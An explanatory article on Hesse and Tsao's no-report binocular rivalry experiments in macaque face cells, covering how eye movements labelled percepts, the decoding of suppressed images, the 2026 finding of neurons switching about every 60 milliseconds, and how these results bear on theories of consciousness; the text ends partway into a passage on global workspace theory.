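# Doris Tsao's no-report studies of face cells and conscious perception

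## How eye movements reveal what a monkey sees

Doris Tsao is a neuroscientist who studies how the brain recognizes faces and other objects, mainly by recording from neurons in macaque monkeys. She and Janis Hesse, her colleague at the California Institute of Technology when this work began, use these recordings to look for a neural correlate of consciousness, which is brain activity that accompanies a particular conscious experience and not merely the stimulus or the response. They ask which brain signals change with the percept (what the subject consciously sees at a given moment) and which change only with the input to the eyes.

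In ordinary viewing, percept and input change together, so they are hard to separate. When a light flashes, neurons in the retina fire and the person sees a flash, so retinal activity correlates with the experience. But the retina also responds to much input that never reaches awareness. An experimenter therefore needs the percept to change while the input stays the same.

In binocular rivalry, one eye is shown a face and the other a house. The viewer sees the face for a few seconds, then the house, then the face again, rather than a steady blend, for as long as both images stay on. Logothetis (1998) recounts in *Single units and conscious vision* that Charles Wheatstone, who invented the stereoscope, described the effect in 1838 after noticing that two different letters, one in each eye, compete instead of fusing. At any moment, the image the viewer sees is called dominant, and the other,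 still on the screen but unseen, is called suppressed.

In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* (2019), the philosopher Ned Block summarizes the prevailing explanation of the alternation. Two pools of neurons, one for each image, inhibit each other. Random noise lets one pool dominate until it weakens through adaptation and the other takes over. Viewers can influence the alternation a little, but they cannot keep seeing one image indefinitely. Since nothing on the screen changes, a neuron whose firing rises and falls with the alternation must be responding to something besides the input.

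Tsao and Hesse look for such neurons in inferotemporal (IT) cortex, the late stage of the visual system, in the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects. Some of these neurons, called face cells, fire much more to faces than to other things. They cluster in a network of connected regions called face patches, which researchers locate with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a brain scan that detects changes in blood oxygen. A patch called ML sends signals to AM, the last patch in the IT hierarchy, where cells' responses depend less on the angle of the face than they do in ML. Hesse and Tsao (2020) point out in *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived...* that most of what neuroscientists know about face cells fits a feedforward account, in which each stage simply filters the output of the stage before. Rivalry is hard to explain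 on that account, because a filter with a constant input should give a constant output.

### Monkeys with levers

Earlier researchers trained monkeys to report what they saw. In 1996 Leopold and Logothetis, in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, described two monkeys that pressed levers to indicate the orientation of a striped grating. Once the monkeys were good at this, the experimenters showed each eye a grating of a different orientation. To check that the monkeys weren't pressing at random during rivalry, the experimenters sometimes faded out one grating until both eyes had the same one. The monkeys' responses matched the change more than 95% of the time. The lengths of the monkeys' rivalry phases, scaled to their mean, also had the same distribution as those of human subjects.

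Six of the 33 neurons they tested in V1 and V2, the first visual areas of the cortex, changed their firing with the reported percept. The figure of about 20% that later papers give for V1 comes from this result, although the recordings could not cleanly separate V1 from V2. In V4, a later visual area, 26 of 68 neurons (38%) changed their firing with the percept.

Logothetis and David Sheinberg then studied IT cortex and the neighboring superior temporal sulcus, publishing their results in 1997. Their monkeys pulled a left lever for a sunburst pattern, a right lever for figures such as people, animals and man-made objects, and neither lever for a physical blend. Around 90% of the cells followed the reported percept. Logothetis took this as a sign that the brain resolves the ambiguity before signals reach these areas, and that activity there might be the physiological correlate of conscious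 perception. Hesse and Tsao later found that face cells carry both images, which counts against the idea that the ambiguity has already been resolved at that stage.

### The report confound

However, to pull the correct lever, these monkeys also had to notice the change, decide what they were now seeing and move an arm. Each step produces brain activity in time with the percept, so a cell that tracks the report could look exactly like one that tracks the experience.

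Stefan Frässle and colleagues tested this concern in 2014. They scanned human volunteers with fMRI while showing a grating drifting left to one eye and a grating drifting right to the other. In one condition the volunteers reported each switch in what they saw. In the other they only watched, and the researchers inferred the switches from their eyes. To isolate activity specific to rivalry, the team compared both conditions with a replay in which the picture itself changed. According to *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* (2023), rivalry-related frontal activity almost disappeared when the volunteers only watched. Frässle's group concluded that the frontal signals were related to introspection and action rather than perception.

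That conclusion has not held up well as a general claim about the frontal lobe. Block notes that electrodes, which are more sensitive than fMRI, have picked up the content of perception in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that made no report. In humans, Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, flashed faint faces that people noticed about half the time, and told them to ignore the faces in certain parts of the screen. The researchers then used a classifier to infer from pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements which of the ignored faces people had seen. Frontal regions still responded more to the seen faces, but some late electrical signals on the scalp were much larger when people had to report. Reporting therefore contaminates the measurements, though it does not account for everything in the frontal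 lobe. The lever experiments could not show how much of the 90% in IT cortex was due to reporting.

A no-report paradigm infers what a subject perceives from some sign other than the subject's own report. Frässle's group used two such signs, pupil size and optokinetic nystagmus. To use pupil size, they made one image brighter than the other, since the pupil narrows when the dominant image is bright and widens when it is dark. Optokinetic nystagmus is a reflex in which the eyes drift along with a moving pattern and then snap back. When the two eyes are shown opposite motions, the slow drift follows the direction that the person sees.

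Both signs predict the percept accurately, but Hesse and Tsao found both unsuitable for their purpose. Pupil size also varies with arousal, surprise and attention, any of which might change when the percept does. *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* (2021) supports this by showing that the pupil's response around a switch combines the effects of the change in perception and the action.

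The drift reflex has a subtler fault, which is that the eye movements change the input that rivalry is used to keep the same under both percepts. Studying face cells requires pictures of objects rather than plain gratings, and if two such pictures move in opposite directions, the eyes will pursue the dominant one. That picture then stays nearly still at the center of gaze, while the suppressed one moves past faster and further out. The reflex also persists in monkeys under low doses of the anesthetic ketamine, which diminish the conscious percept, so it is a doubtful sign of what an animal consciously sees.

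### Following the spot

Hesse and Tsao's substitute builds on a task that many laboratory monkeys already know, keeping their eyes on a small spot on a screen. The monkey wears goggles with a red filter over one eye and a cyan filter over the other, so each eye receives a different image from the same display. One eye gets a face and the other an object. In the human version, one pair was Barack Obama and a taco. Each image has its own fixation spot just above, below, left or right of the center. Both spots jump between these positions every 800 milliseconds and are never in the same position at once.

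Suppression normally hides an image's spot along with the image. While the monkey sees the face, it generally sees only the face's spot, and its eyes jump to it. When the object becomes dominant, the face's spot disappears and the monkey starts following the object's spot. Each trial is the 800 milliseconds between jumps. The experimenters allow 350 milliseconds for the eyes to react, then check whether the gaze rested on one of the spots for at least half of the trial. If it did, they infer that the monkey saw the image containing that spot.

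The monkey earns the same juice for following either spot, so it has nothing to gain from working out which picture it is seeing. No particular eye movement is specific to the face either, because both spots visit all four positions, and over many trials the eyes go up, down, left and right under both percepts. The monkey's behavior still depends on its percept, but the design removes the fixed link between one percept and one movement that a lever creates.

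Hesse and Tsao also ran a physical condition, in which only one eye received an image, with a single spot, and the image switched between face and object. In the rivalry condition, both images stayed on and only the percept switched. They judged a neuron's behavior in rivalry against its behavior in the physical condition.

The method's design makes it coarse in time, since a percept that comes and goes between two jumps of the spots will leave little trace in the eye movements. For several analyses, Hesse and Tsao therefore kept a trial only if the next trial gave the same percept. The design also forces every trial into one of two categories, although viewers in rivalry sometimes see patchworks of both images. Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues (2025), in *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry*, object to reducing a rich experience to a few fixed categories in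 this way. Hesse and Tsao tried to keep patchworks rare by placing the pictures on stripes that ran at right angles in the two eyes and by filtering the pictures in the same way. Their human subjects all said they saw no mixture on most trials.

The experiment with human subjects tested whether the spot a person follows shows what they see. Six people who did not know the study's purpose followed the spots while pressing buttons to report whether they saw the face or the object. The spot and the button agreed on 86% to 98% of trials, depending on the person, with an average of 93%. Guessing would have given about 50%. In the roughly one trial in fourteen where they disagreed, either the spot gave the wrong label or the button press was wrong or late, and the experiment could not distinguish between these. Nobody could repeat the check on the monkeys, because they had no way to report what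 they saw.

By design, the two monkeys had never learned to signal a percept in any experiment. They already knew how to fixate a spot, and they learned the new version within one day and two days, reaching the criterion of following a spot on at least 80% of trials. Humans needed two-second trials to keep up with the jumps, but the monkeys were quick enough for 800-millisecond trials, which showed more precisely when the percept changed.

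Hesse and Tsao also had to balance the contrast of the two images, because most individuals have a stronger eye, and its image would otherwise dominate for most of the session. Raising the contrast of an image shortens the time it spends suppressed, so they adjusted the two contrasts until each monkey followed both spots equally often. Afterwards the median period of dominance was 7.2 seconds for both faces and objects. The balancing explains why the two medians match, but they are also close to the human subjects' medians of 8.1 and 8.3 seconds, as judged from button presses, which suggests that the monkeys were going through much the same alternation. A typical period covers nine trials in a row, so a single mislabeled trial is unlikely to be mistaken for a real switch and back.

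### The bored monkey

A monkey that no longer reports what it sees with a lever can still think about what it sees. Block calls this the bored monkey problem. He raised it about experiments in which monkeys spend hours watching gratings drift up and down with nothing to do but fixate. A monkey might start thinking about the upward motion while seeing it and about the downward motion while seeing that, and the electrodes might then record the thinking instead of the seeing. Unrelated thoughts would not systematically bias the recordings, because they would not line up with one percept or the other.

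Pictures of faces probably make the bored monkey problem worse, because a monkey that sees a face come and go every seven seconds has a ready-made category for it. In *Finessing the Bored Monkey Problem* (2020), Block favored moving dots partly because they fit no such category, so subjects cannot say to themselves "There is the face again."

Hesse and Tsao concede that the confound is very difficult to remove entirely. They reply that the monkeys were busy chasing the spots, a very challenging and unrelated task, which should at least ease the concern. How much depends on how demanding the task really was. The monkeys learned it in a day or two and then did it at more than twice the human pace, so they may well have had some attention to spare.

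The location of the electrodes provides a better defense. Block was objecting to recordings from the prefrontal cortex, which does much of the brain's thinking. An inner remark about a face could be mistaken for perception in ML or AM only if signals travelled back into the visual system and changed the firing there. This could happen, since IT cortex is connected to prefrontal areas, but it takes an extra step that isn't required when the recordings are from prefrontal cortex.

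Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022) make a related complaint in *The No-Report Paradigm*. They think people with no task soon stop paying attention and let their minds wander. On this view, Frässle compared engaged volunteers with disengaged ones, and the missing frontal activity may reflect the disengagement. They exempt Hesse and Tsao's experiment because following the spot is itself engaging.

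Block's remedy is to use images so alike that people don't notice the switches and therefore don't think about them. He cites a 2015 experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues, which used fields of moving dots. Phillips and Morales replied in *The Fundamental Problem with No-Cognition Paradigms* (2020) that nothing in that design stops people from thinking. They also argued that images people cannot tell apart look the same, so the rivalry may be going on outside awareness. Block answers that two experiences can differ without differing noticeably. This is hard to test, since the evidence that two experiences differ would normally be that someone noticed the difference.

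Recent work mostly takes a modest view of what no-report methods achieve. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a July 2026 review of electrode recordings from human brains, states that such studies try to separate experience from outward report, not from judgments people keep to themselves. Smith (2026), in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, is more optimistic and finds that results with and without report largely agree. That agreement suggests that pulling levers and pressing buttons does not greatly distort the results, but it does little to resolve Block's problem, because private thoughts could be present in both kinds of experiment.

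*Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness* (October 2026) describes an attempt to minimize all processing that comes after perception. The experimenters varied what people knew about a stimulus in advance, and asked only afterwards whether they had been aware of it. They therefore could not tell what anyone had seen on a given trial, and the trials they counted as "aware" may be a mixture. Hesse and Tsao's method, by contrast, lets them infer what the monkey sees on nearly every 800-millisecond trial, which they needed to compare single trials across many neurons, but it does not prevent the monkey from thinking about what it sees.

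## What face cells encoded in the 2020 experiments

Hesse and Tsao used eye movements to label each 800-millisecond trial by what the monkey saw, then compared each neuron's firing when the monkey saw the face with its firing when the monkey saw the object. They recorded 1,134 cells in the two monkeys and concentrated on 558 selective cells, which fired at reliably different rates to the face and the object in the physical condition. Most of these fired more to the face, partly because the experimenters had screened 20 faces and 41 objects and picked the face that excited the recorded cells most and the object that excited them least.

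In ML, 200 of the 348 selective cells (57%) followed the percept in rivalry with the same preference they had shown in the physical condition. A cell that fired more to a face shown alone also fired more when the monkey saw the face in rivalry. In AM, the later stage, 153 of 210 cells (73%) followed the percept in this way.

Firing changed with the percept in the opposite direction in 34 ML cells (10%) and 5 AM cells (2%). About 2.5% of cells would fall in this group by chance under the statistical test, which is enough to account for the 5 in AM but not the 34 in ML.

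Both percentages are below the 90% from the lever experiments. Reporting may have inflated the older figure, but other differences could also explain the gap. The older experiments recorded from a wider area and used different images and analysis. Eye movements must also sometimes give the wrong label for the percept, which makes a cell look less tied to the percept than it is.

Hesse and Tsao used a modulation index to measure how strongly each cell's firing changed. The index is the response to the face minus the response to the object, divided by their sum. It runs from -1 (the cell fires only to the object) to 1 (only to the face), and 0 means no difference. Suppose a hypothetical cell fires 30 spikes per trial to a face shown alone and 10 to an object shown alone. Its index in the physical condition is (30 − 10) / (30 + 10) = 0.5. If it fires 24 spikes in rivalry when the monkey sees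 the face and 16 when the monkey sees the object, its index in rivalry is (24 − 16) / (24 + 16) = 0.2. Its firing therefore changes with the percept, but less than half as strongly as it does with a real change of image.

The real cells behaved broadly like this one. Across all 558, the indices in the two conditions were correlated (r = 0.70), and they were smaller on average during rivalry.

The red and cyan goggles could have produced the first result. If the face and its spot always appear in red in one eye, a cell that responds to red, or to a spot in that eye, will fire more whenever the monkey follows the face's spot, and will look like a cell that follows the percept of a face. Hesse and Tsao therefore swapped the images between the eyes, which also swapped their colors, and tested 313 cells. If a cell were driven by color or by the eye, its modulation index should change sign after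 the swap. Most cells kept the same sign in both the physical condition and rivalry, so they were following the image.

### One trial at a time

An average over many trials can't show why the changes are weaker in rivalry. The hypothetical cell might fire exactly as it does to a face alone whenever the monkey really sees the face, with some wrongly labeled trials pulling the average down. Or it might give an in-between response on nearly every trial. The cell mirrors the percept in the first case but not in the second.

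A single neuron's responses are too noisy for identifying the image reliably on a single trial. In Hesse and Tsao's recordings, a classifier using one neuron at a time was correct on an average of 61% of trials in the physical condition and 55% in rivalry; chance was 50% in both. They therefore recorded from many cells at once, using probes with 32 electrode sites and, in three sessions, prototypes with 128. One of the 128-site probes recorded 81 ML cells simultaneously, 63 of them face-selective.

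They used a linear decoder to classify each trial as face or object from these recordings. The decoder multiplies each cell's spike count over the trial by a weight for that cell, adds up the results and classifies the trial based on the total. The experimenters fit the weights on all the trials but one, tested the decoder on the one left out, and repeated this for every trial.

In the physical condition, the decoder was right on 95% of trials on average and 99% in the best of 12 sessions. In rivalry, it matched the percept inferred from the eyes on 78% of trials on average and 88% in the best session. Wrong labels probably explain part of the gap, since they count against the decoder even when it identifies the percept correctly. But if 7% of the labels were wrong, matching the rate of disagreement in the human test, and the cells were otherwise as informative as in the physical condition,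 the decoder should have averaged about 89%. This estimate is rough, because nobody knows how often the monkeys' labels were wrong, and wrong labels also make the decoder learn worse weights. Still, it suggests that the cells themselves responded differently in rivalry.

### Between face and object

Hesse and Tsao first noticed a difference between rivalry and the physical condition after saccades, the quick jumps of the eyes. In rivalry, face-selective cells fired in bursts after saccades even while the monkey was seeing the object. In the physical condition, firing fell after a saccade if the object was on the screen and rose if the face was, starting about 130 milliseconds after the eyes began to move. In rivalry, it rose whether the monkey saw the face or the object, though less for the object, so the suppressed face still seemed to be driving the cells.

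They then scaled the population's response to each saccade so that the average response was -1 to the object alone and 1 to the face alone. In the physical condition, the responses formed two clusters, one for each image. In rivalry, they formed a single cluster in between.

Mislabeling can't produce this pattern. If the cells mirrored the percept, a wrong label would put a face response in the object group without changing the response itself. Pooling all the trials regardless of label should then still give two clusters, but in rivalry it gave one. In both ML and AM, responses measured from the start of each trial, instead of from the saccades, also covered a narrower range in rivalry than in the physical condition.

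Patchwork percepts, in which a monkey sees half a face and half an object, are harder to dismiss because they might well produce a response halfway between the two. To find out how common such trials would have to be to explain the rivalry responses, Hesse and Tsao averaged pairs of face and object responses from the physical condition, mimicking an even mixture, and substituted these averages for a growing share of the real responses. The simulated responses became statistically indistinguishable from those in rivalry only when 50% to 70% of trials were mixtures.

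The human subjects reported seeing no mixture on most trials, and Hesse and Tsao assume the same holds for monkeys. This makes mixtures an unlikely explanation, but "most trials" only means more than half, so a subject who saw mixtures on 40% of trials could have truthfully given that answer. However, evenly split mixtures are the worst case, and less even ones would have to be more common to have the same effect.

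Recordings from people with electrodes implanted for neurosurgery also show in-between responses. In *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025) studied a region that responds to the shapes of objects. They used flash suppression, in which showing a new image to one eye makes the image already shown to the other eye disappear from awareness. Of 36 selective neurons, 23 followed the percept, but 35 responded less strongly when flash suppression brought the preferred image into view than when that image physically replaced the other. The patients said they saw nothing of the suppressed image, so patchworks are a less likely explanation here.

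However, an in-between response doesn't show that a cell carries information about *which* image is suppressed. Visual neurons often respond less to a preferred image when another image is shown with it, an effect called normalization. The physical condition had one image on the screen and rivalry had two, so the presence of a second image alone might have weakened the responses. Vanhoyland and colleagues used only one pair of images and could not test this further.

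### The hidden image

Hesse and Tsao added the decisive experiment, which used three images instead of two, during peer review. Reviewers for the journal eLife had found the initial results compelling but said they largely confirmed the work of the 1990s, with the no-report method as the main novelty. The reviewers asked whether mislabeling and patchworks might explain the weaker responses, but they did not require new experiments.

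The experiments use three images, A, B and C. In some blocks of trials, A competes with B, and in others A competes with C. The experimenters select the trials on which the monkey sees A, so the percept is always the same but the suppressed image is B or C, depending on the block. They then train a linear decoder to tell from the neurons' activity which kind of block a trial came from. If the cells carry only the percept, the decoder should be right half the time, which is chance. For comparison, they repeat the analysis with trials on which A is suppressed and the monkey sees B or C.

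| Dominant image | Suppressed image | Decoding accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B or C | 74% |
| B or C | A | 88% |

The cells carried information about an image that the monkey apparently did not see, though less than about the one it did see. To find out how accurate a decoder could be by chance, the experimenters shuffled the labels 100 times and repeated the analysis. The resulting accuracies were well below 74%.

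Mislabeling comes back as an objection here, because this test relies on choosing trials by what the monkey saw. Suppose the cells carry only the percept. On a correctly labeled trial the monkey sees A, and the decoder can do no better than chance. But if the monkey was really seeing B or C, the decoder can pick that up from the percept. Assume, generously, that it is right on every such trial. If a share *m* of the trials is mislabeled, its accuracy will be

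*m* × 100% + (1 − *m*) × 50% = 50% + *m*/2.

With 7% of trials mislabeled, as in the human test, that comes to 53.5%. To reach 74%, 48% of the labels would have to be wrong, making the eye movements about as informative as a coin toss. By the same reasoning, with labels that bad, cells that carried only the percept could have given at most 76% in the comparison test, where the result was 88%.

Hesse and Tsao make a similar argument without relying on the human error rate. In the same session, a decoder distinguished trials on which the monkey saw A from trials on which it saw B with 89% accuracy. The screen was the same in both cases, so they reason that the decoder must have used the percept, and that at least 89% of the labels must therefore have been right. If the other 11% were wrong, decoding accuracy for the suppressed image would be at most 55.5%.

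The reviewers also asked about eye-tracking quality, because the camera filmed one eye through a colored filter. The typical jitter was 0.038 degrees of visual angle and the spots were at least 1.4 degrees apart, so measurement noise is unlikely to have produced many wrong labels.

The formula also applies to patchworks. If part of B or C is visible on a trial, the decoder may be picking up that part, so patchworks could explain the whole result only if about 48% of trials were mixed. That figure is close to the bottom of the simulation's range. Patchworks are therefore still somewhat more plausible than wrong labels, but either problem would have to affect about half of all trials to explain the result.

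Neither calculation accounts for a weakness in the trial schedule. A–B and A–C trials came in separate blocks of 20, each about 16 seconds long. A neuron's firing rate can drift over such periods, for example because the animal becomes more or less alert. The experimenters tested the decoder on each trial after training it on all the others, including those from the same block, which shared the tested trial's drift and correct answer. Some of the decoder's accuracy could therefore have come from detecting the block instead of the suppressed image. Shuffling the labels trial by trial would not reveal this, because it would also break up the blocks. The blocks alternated more than 60 times, so slow drifts should largely have evened out, and I doubt the remaining ones account for most of the 24 points above chance. Leaving a whole block out of the training data at a time would have been a better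 test.

The evidence is also narrow. It comes from a single session in one monkey's ML, and the corresponding test in AM is missing.

### The same cells

A population of face cells could encode both images even if no single cell did. Some cells might respond only to the dominant image and others only to the suppressed one. A philosopher or neuroscientist looking for a dedicated set of "conscious" cells would hope to find something like this.

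To check whether separate groups of cells encoded the dominant and suppressed images, Hesse and Tsao calculated two modulation indices for each of 66 selective cells from the three-image session. One measured how the cell's firing changed when the dominant image switched between B and C with A suppressed. The other measured the change when the suppressed image switched between B and C with A dominant. If the groups were separate, cells with a large value on one index should have a value near zero on the other. Instead, the two indices were positively correlated (r = 0.55). Cells that fired more to B than to C when the monkey saw them also tended to do so when B and C were suppressed.

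By itself, this correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. If the monkey actually saw B or C on a few trials labeled "A seen", the cell's index for the suppressed image would include some of its response to the dominant one, which alone would make the two indices agree. The correlation's value as evidence therefore depends on the decoding result, which mislabeling can't easily explain.

A correlation of 0.55 also allows for many exceptions. In their reply to the reviewers, Hesse and Tsao wrote that they had found no evidence for separate populations. In the published paper, they went further and wrote that the result rules out a subpopulation purely reflecting consciousness. The first wording fits the data better, since 66 cells from one session can't exclude a small group of such cells.

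Michel (2020), in *Inferotemporal cells represent both conscious and unconscious percepts in binocular rivalry*, finds the case against dedicated cells convincing. He is less sure that activity in IT is enough for conscious perception of a face. He points out that rivalry can occur between images that people are not aware of, so the process that settles the competition may come before the one that makes perception of the winning image conscious. A difference in activity between dominant and suppressed images might then include preconditions of consciousness as well as its correlate.

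The reviewers asked why suppressed images affected IT cells in this experiment when the lever experiments had reportedly found almost no response to them. Hesse and Tsao replied that this was a common misreading of the lever experiments, one they had shared at first. In the 1997 data too, responses changed less during rivalry than when the image physically changed, and cells did not fall silent when the monkey saw the image they responded to less. But those recordings used one electrode at a time and averaged over trials, so readers could attribute the weaker changes to monkeys pulling the wrong lever. Hesse and Tsao think that IT cells typically encode both images during rivalry, whether or not the animal reports what it sees.

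### Blends and turns

Hesse and Tsao sketch three models of how a cell might respond in rivalry. In Model I, the cell's response follows the percept, so it responds to a dominant face exactly as it would to a face alone. The three-image test is direct evidence against this model, which predicts that a monkey seeing A would produce the same activity whether B or C was suppressed, and that no decoder could tell which one it was. The single cluster of in-between responses is also a problem for the model.

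In the other two models, the same cells encode both images, which Hesse and Tsao call multiplexing. In Model IIa, a cell's firing rate is a weighted average of its responses to the two images, with more weight on the dominant one. Individual spikes occur at random around that rate, so no particular spike represents only the face or only the object. The hypothetical cell from earlier fits this model if the weights are 70% and 30%. It fires 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24 spikes when the face is dominant and 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 when the object is dominant.

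In Model IIb, some spikes carry information about the percept and others about what is physically on the screen. The two kinds might differ in their timing within a fast rhythm of brain activity, or in whether other neurons fire at the same moment. In a simple version, the invented cell would respond as if to the face alone for 70% of the trial and as if to the object alone for the remaining 30%, again firing 24 spikes.

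The 2020 analyses could not distinguish between these models because they added up each cell's spikes over an entire 800-millisecond trial, or averaged its response over 400 milliseconds after a saccade. Both models can produce the same result. The difference matters for the search for a neural correlate of consciousness because only in Model IIb could researchers identify particular spikes as carrying the percept. In Model IIa, some later stage would have to extract the percept from the blend by weighting the cells' activity, much as a decoder does. The later recordings favor Model IIb. According to The Transmitter's *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026), the neurons alternate between representing the seen and unseen images about every 60 milliseconds.

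## The 2026 recordings and what both studies mean for theories of consciousness

In October 2026, Hesse, Tsao and several colleagues posted a preprint that bears on whether face cells steadily blend the two images (Model IIa) or divide their spikes between them (Model IIb). Hesse and Tsao, now at the University of California, Berkeley, again put red and cyan filters in front of monkeys' eyes, but they showed two faces instead of a face and an object. They also used flash suppression to control the percept instead of waiting for it to alternate by itself.

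The experimenters show face A to one eye for a few seconds, then show face B to the other eye while A stays on, so that B replaces A in awareness. This method gives more precise timing than the jumping spots, which provided one label per 800 milliseconds, because the experimenters know exactly when B appears.

The monkeys gave no sign of what they saw. Starr (2026), in *Your Brain May Be Switching Between Two Versions of Reality*, reports that the researchers tried the procedure on people, who confirmed that B dominated. The researchers then assumed the same was true for the two macaques. Wilkins (2026), in *Scientists Find Evidence That the Human Brain Is Constantly Snapping*, implies that the team also monitored brain activity in humans, but in Starr's more detailed account, the electrodes were in the monkeys and the people only established what a viewer sees.

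The team recorded from IT cortex and from prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Starr reports that they recorded hundreds of neurons at once. *猴子神经信号揭示：眼不见，不代表脑不知* (侯, 2026) gives a figure of thousands, but that is how many the technique can record.

Recording many cells matters because a single cell fires few spikes in a short time. The hypothetical cell from the 2020 experiments, which fires 30 spikes per trial to its preferred image and 10 to the other, would average 2.25 and 0.75 spikes in 60 milliseconds. Chance often produces a difference that big. Two faces are also harder to tell apart than a face and an object, since most face cells respond to both faces.

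### Taking turns

The researchers first showed each face alone to learn the pattern of activity it evoked. When B joined A on the screen, the neurons alternated between the two patterns instead of settling into B's. Each pattern lasted about 60 milliseconds at a time, which makes roughly 15 switches a second, or seven to eight full cycles from B to A and back.

If a screen alternated between two faces at that pace, a person would notice the flicker at once, but people in flash suppression see a steady B. Unless monkeys differ from people in this respect, the neurons were switching while the percept stayed the same.

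Earlier studies in monkeys had found only weak responses to images outside awareness. In the new recordings, according to 侯, the signals for the seen and unseen faces were about equally strong. Starr adds that the neurons distinguished the seen face's features more sharply during its turns than the unseen face's features during its own turns. The two findings are compatible because a population of neurons can respond as strongly to one face as to another while encoding its details less precisely.

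The team could also reconstruct both faces from the activity. Tsao's laboratory had already worked out how to do this for faces shown alone. In 2017, Le Chang and Tsao found that a face cell's firing rises steadily as a face changes in one direction, which may combine many features of shape and texture. The direction differs from cell to cell, so a computer can use the responses of many cells to work out a face's features and draw it.

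RexMolón's *Descubren que el cerebro alterna entre imágenes visibles e invisibles* reports that essentially the same neurons represented both faces. This agrees with the 2020 finding of multiplexing and extends it to prefrontal cortex. The switching favors Model IIb, because if each cell gave a steady blend, as in Model IIa, the population would represent a composite of A and B at every moment.

However, noise could make a steady blend look like switching. A decoder that must label the activity as A or B every few milliseconds will flip between them if the activity stays near the boundary. One safeguard is to sort the moments into A and B using one group of neurons and reconstruct the faces from another. The second group would produce A in one set of moments and B in the other if the population really switches, but the same composite in both if the cells encode a blend with independent noise.

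In the 2020 study, most selective cells followed the percept on average. If the same switching occurs in ordinary rivalry, the seen image must therefore get longer turns or stronger coding. If both images got equal time and drove the cells equally well, the hypothetical cell would fire 20 spikes per trial whichever image the monkey saw, and its average over a trial could not reveal the percept. The sharper coding of the seen face could help explain the 2020 result, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough.

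Theofanis Panagiotaropoulos, a neuroscientist at the University of Athens, thinks earlier researchers missed the switching because they recorded one neuron at a time and averaged over trials and cells. The switches can come at different moments on each trial, so averaging blends them into a constant mixture. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hesse and Tsao recorded many cells at once in 2020. Their 800-millisecond trials each spanned about 13 turns, which would have hidden the switching no matter how many cells they recorded.

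John Sakon, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found some of the results less surprising and pointed to a similar flicker in rats. He probably had in mind a 2011 experiment by Karel Jezek and colleagues. They taught rats to recognize two boxes by their lights, then abruptly switched from one box's lights to the other's. Cells in the hippocampus, which represent the animal's location, flickered between their maps of the two boxes at about eight cycles a second. That is close to the pace in the monkeys, but the experiment did not test what the rats were aware of.

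Switching also occurs when an animal perceives both stimuli. In 2018, Valeria Caruso, Jennifer Groh and colleagues played two sounds at once to monkeys trained to look toward each sound in turn. Some neurons in the auditory midbrain appeared to alternate between their responses to the two sounds, even though the monkeys could locate both. Alternation may therefore be a general way for neurons to handle two stimuli. If so, it would not explain why one of two faces stays out of awareness. Showing monkeys two plainly visible faces side by side would be a useful comparison.

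### The newer face

Hesse and Tsao had themselves criticized flash suppression in 2020 because the input differs between the conditions being compared. To compare face B seen with face B suppressed, an experimenter has to show A before B on some trials and B before A on others, so the earlier input differs even if the final displays match.

This matters most for the sharper coding of the seen face, because the seen face is also the newer one on every trial. Neurons respond strongly when an image appears and then adapt, so after a few seconds of A they may encode A less precisely whether or not the monkey is aware of it. Ordinary rivalry would separate the effects of awareness and novelty. If both images stay on long enough, A becomes dominant again without reappearing on the screen, so novelty could not explain it if A's coding then sharpened. The jumping spots from 2020 could show roughly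 when A became dominant again.

Returning to the spots would also provide evidence of what the monkeys themselves perceive. The claim that the switching happens under a constant percept now depends on human reports. People and monkeys probably respond similarly to flash suppression on average, but suppression may fail on some trials, and the monkey's behavior would not identify those trials. Failed trials alone would not explain the switching well, because the monkey's percept would have to change 15 times a second.

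The recordings don't show that the monkey's experience switches on and off with what the preprint calls "conscious and suppressed micro-epochs." A "conscious" micro-epoch is a stretch of about 60 milliseconds in which the neurons represent the face that people report seeing. *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), published in The Transmitter, questions a more basic assumption, that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations, and blames it for the field's impasse.

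### Winning without awareness

Lucia Melloni, a neuroscientist at Ruhr University Bochum, considers the preprint careful work on neural processing but says it does not address why the brain becomes conscious of one image and not the other. Starr also notes that the findings do not explain this.

These may be separate problems if, as Michel argued about the 2020 study, the brain can settle the competition before the person becomes conscious of the winning image. Neurons that favor the winner would then indicate *which* image the person will see if they see anything, but something else might determine whether they see it.

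In 2016, Jinyou Zou, Sheng He and Peng Zhang provided evidence that images in the two eyes can compete outside awareness. They used colored gratings that reversed so quickly that people saw only a uniform field. Brief test flashes showed that the invisible gratings in the two eyes were still suppressing each other. A neuron that tracked the dominant grating in this experiment would do so while the person saw no grating.

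Later work on human brains also places much of the competition early in visual processing. *Mesoscale cortical mechanisms of perceptual conflict resolution in binocular rivalry* (2025) attributes local competition to inhibitory circuits in sensory cortex, and the joining of local results into one percept to feedback from a parietal attention network. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary (2025) places these circuits in early sensory cortex and reports that the feedback was specific to one eye, even though participants did not know which eye was receiving which image.

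Even if images compete in early areas, the losing image can still travel further. In Hesse and Tsao's recordings, it reached IT and prefrontal cortex in enough detail to be reconstructed. Inhibition in early areas might bias the competition without blocking the losing image's signal.

By Michel's argument, the sharper coding of the seen face in the 2026 study could be a sign that the face has won the competition, and awareness of it could depend on something further. Gratings like Zou's could in principle test this. If the winning pattern were coded more sharply even when the subject saw neither pattern, sharper coding would not be enough for awareness.

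### Theories that give the frontal lobe a role

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into a theory of the brain. According to the theory, specialized processes handle information unconsciously until some of it enters a widespread network that includes prefrontal cortex. The network then "ignites", with a surge of activity that keeps the information available to memory, speech and planning. In this theory, that availability makes the information conscious.

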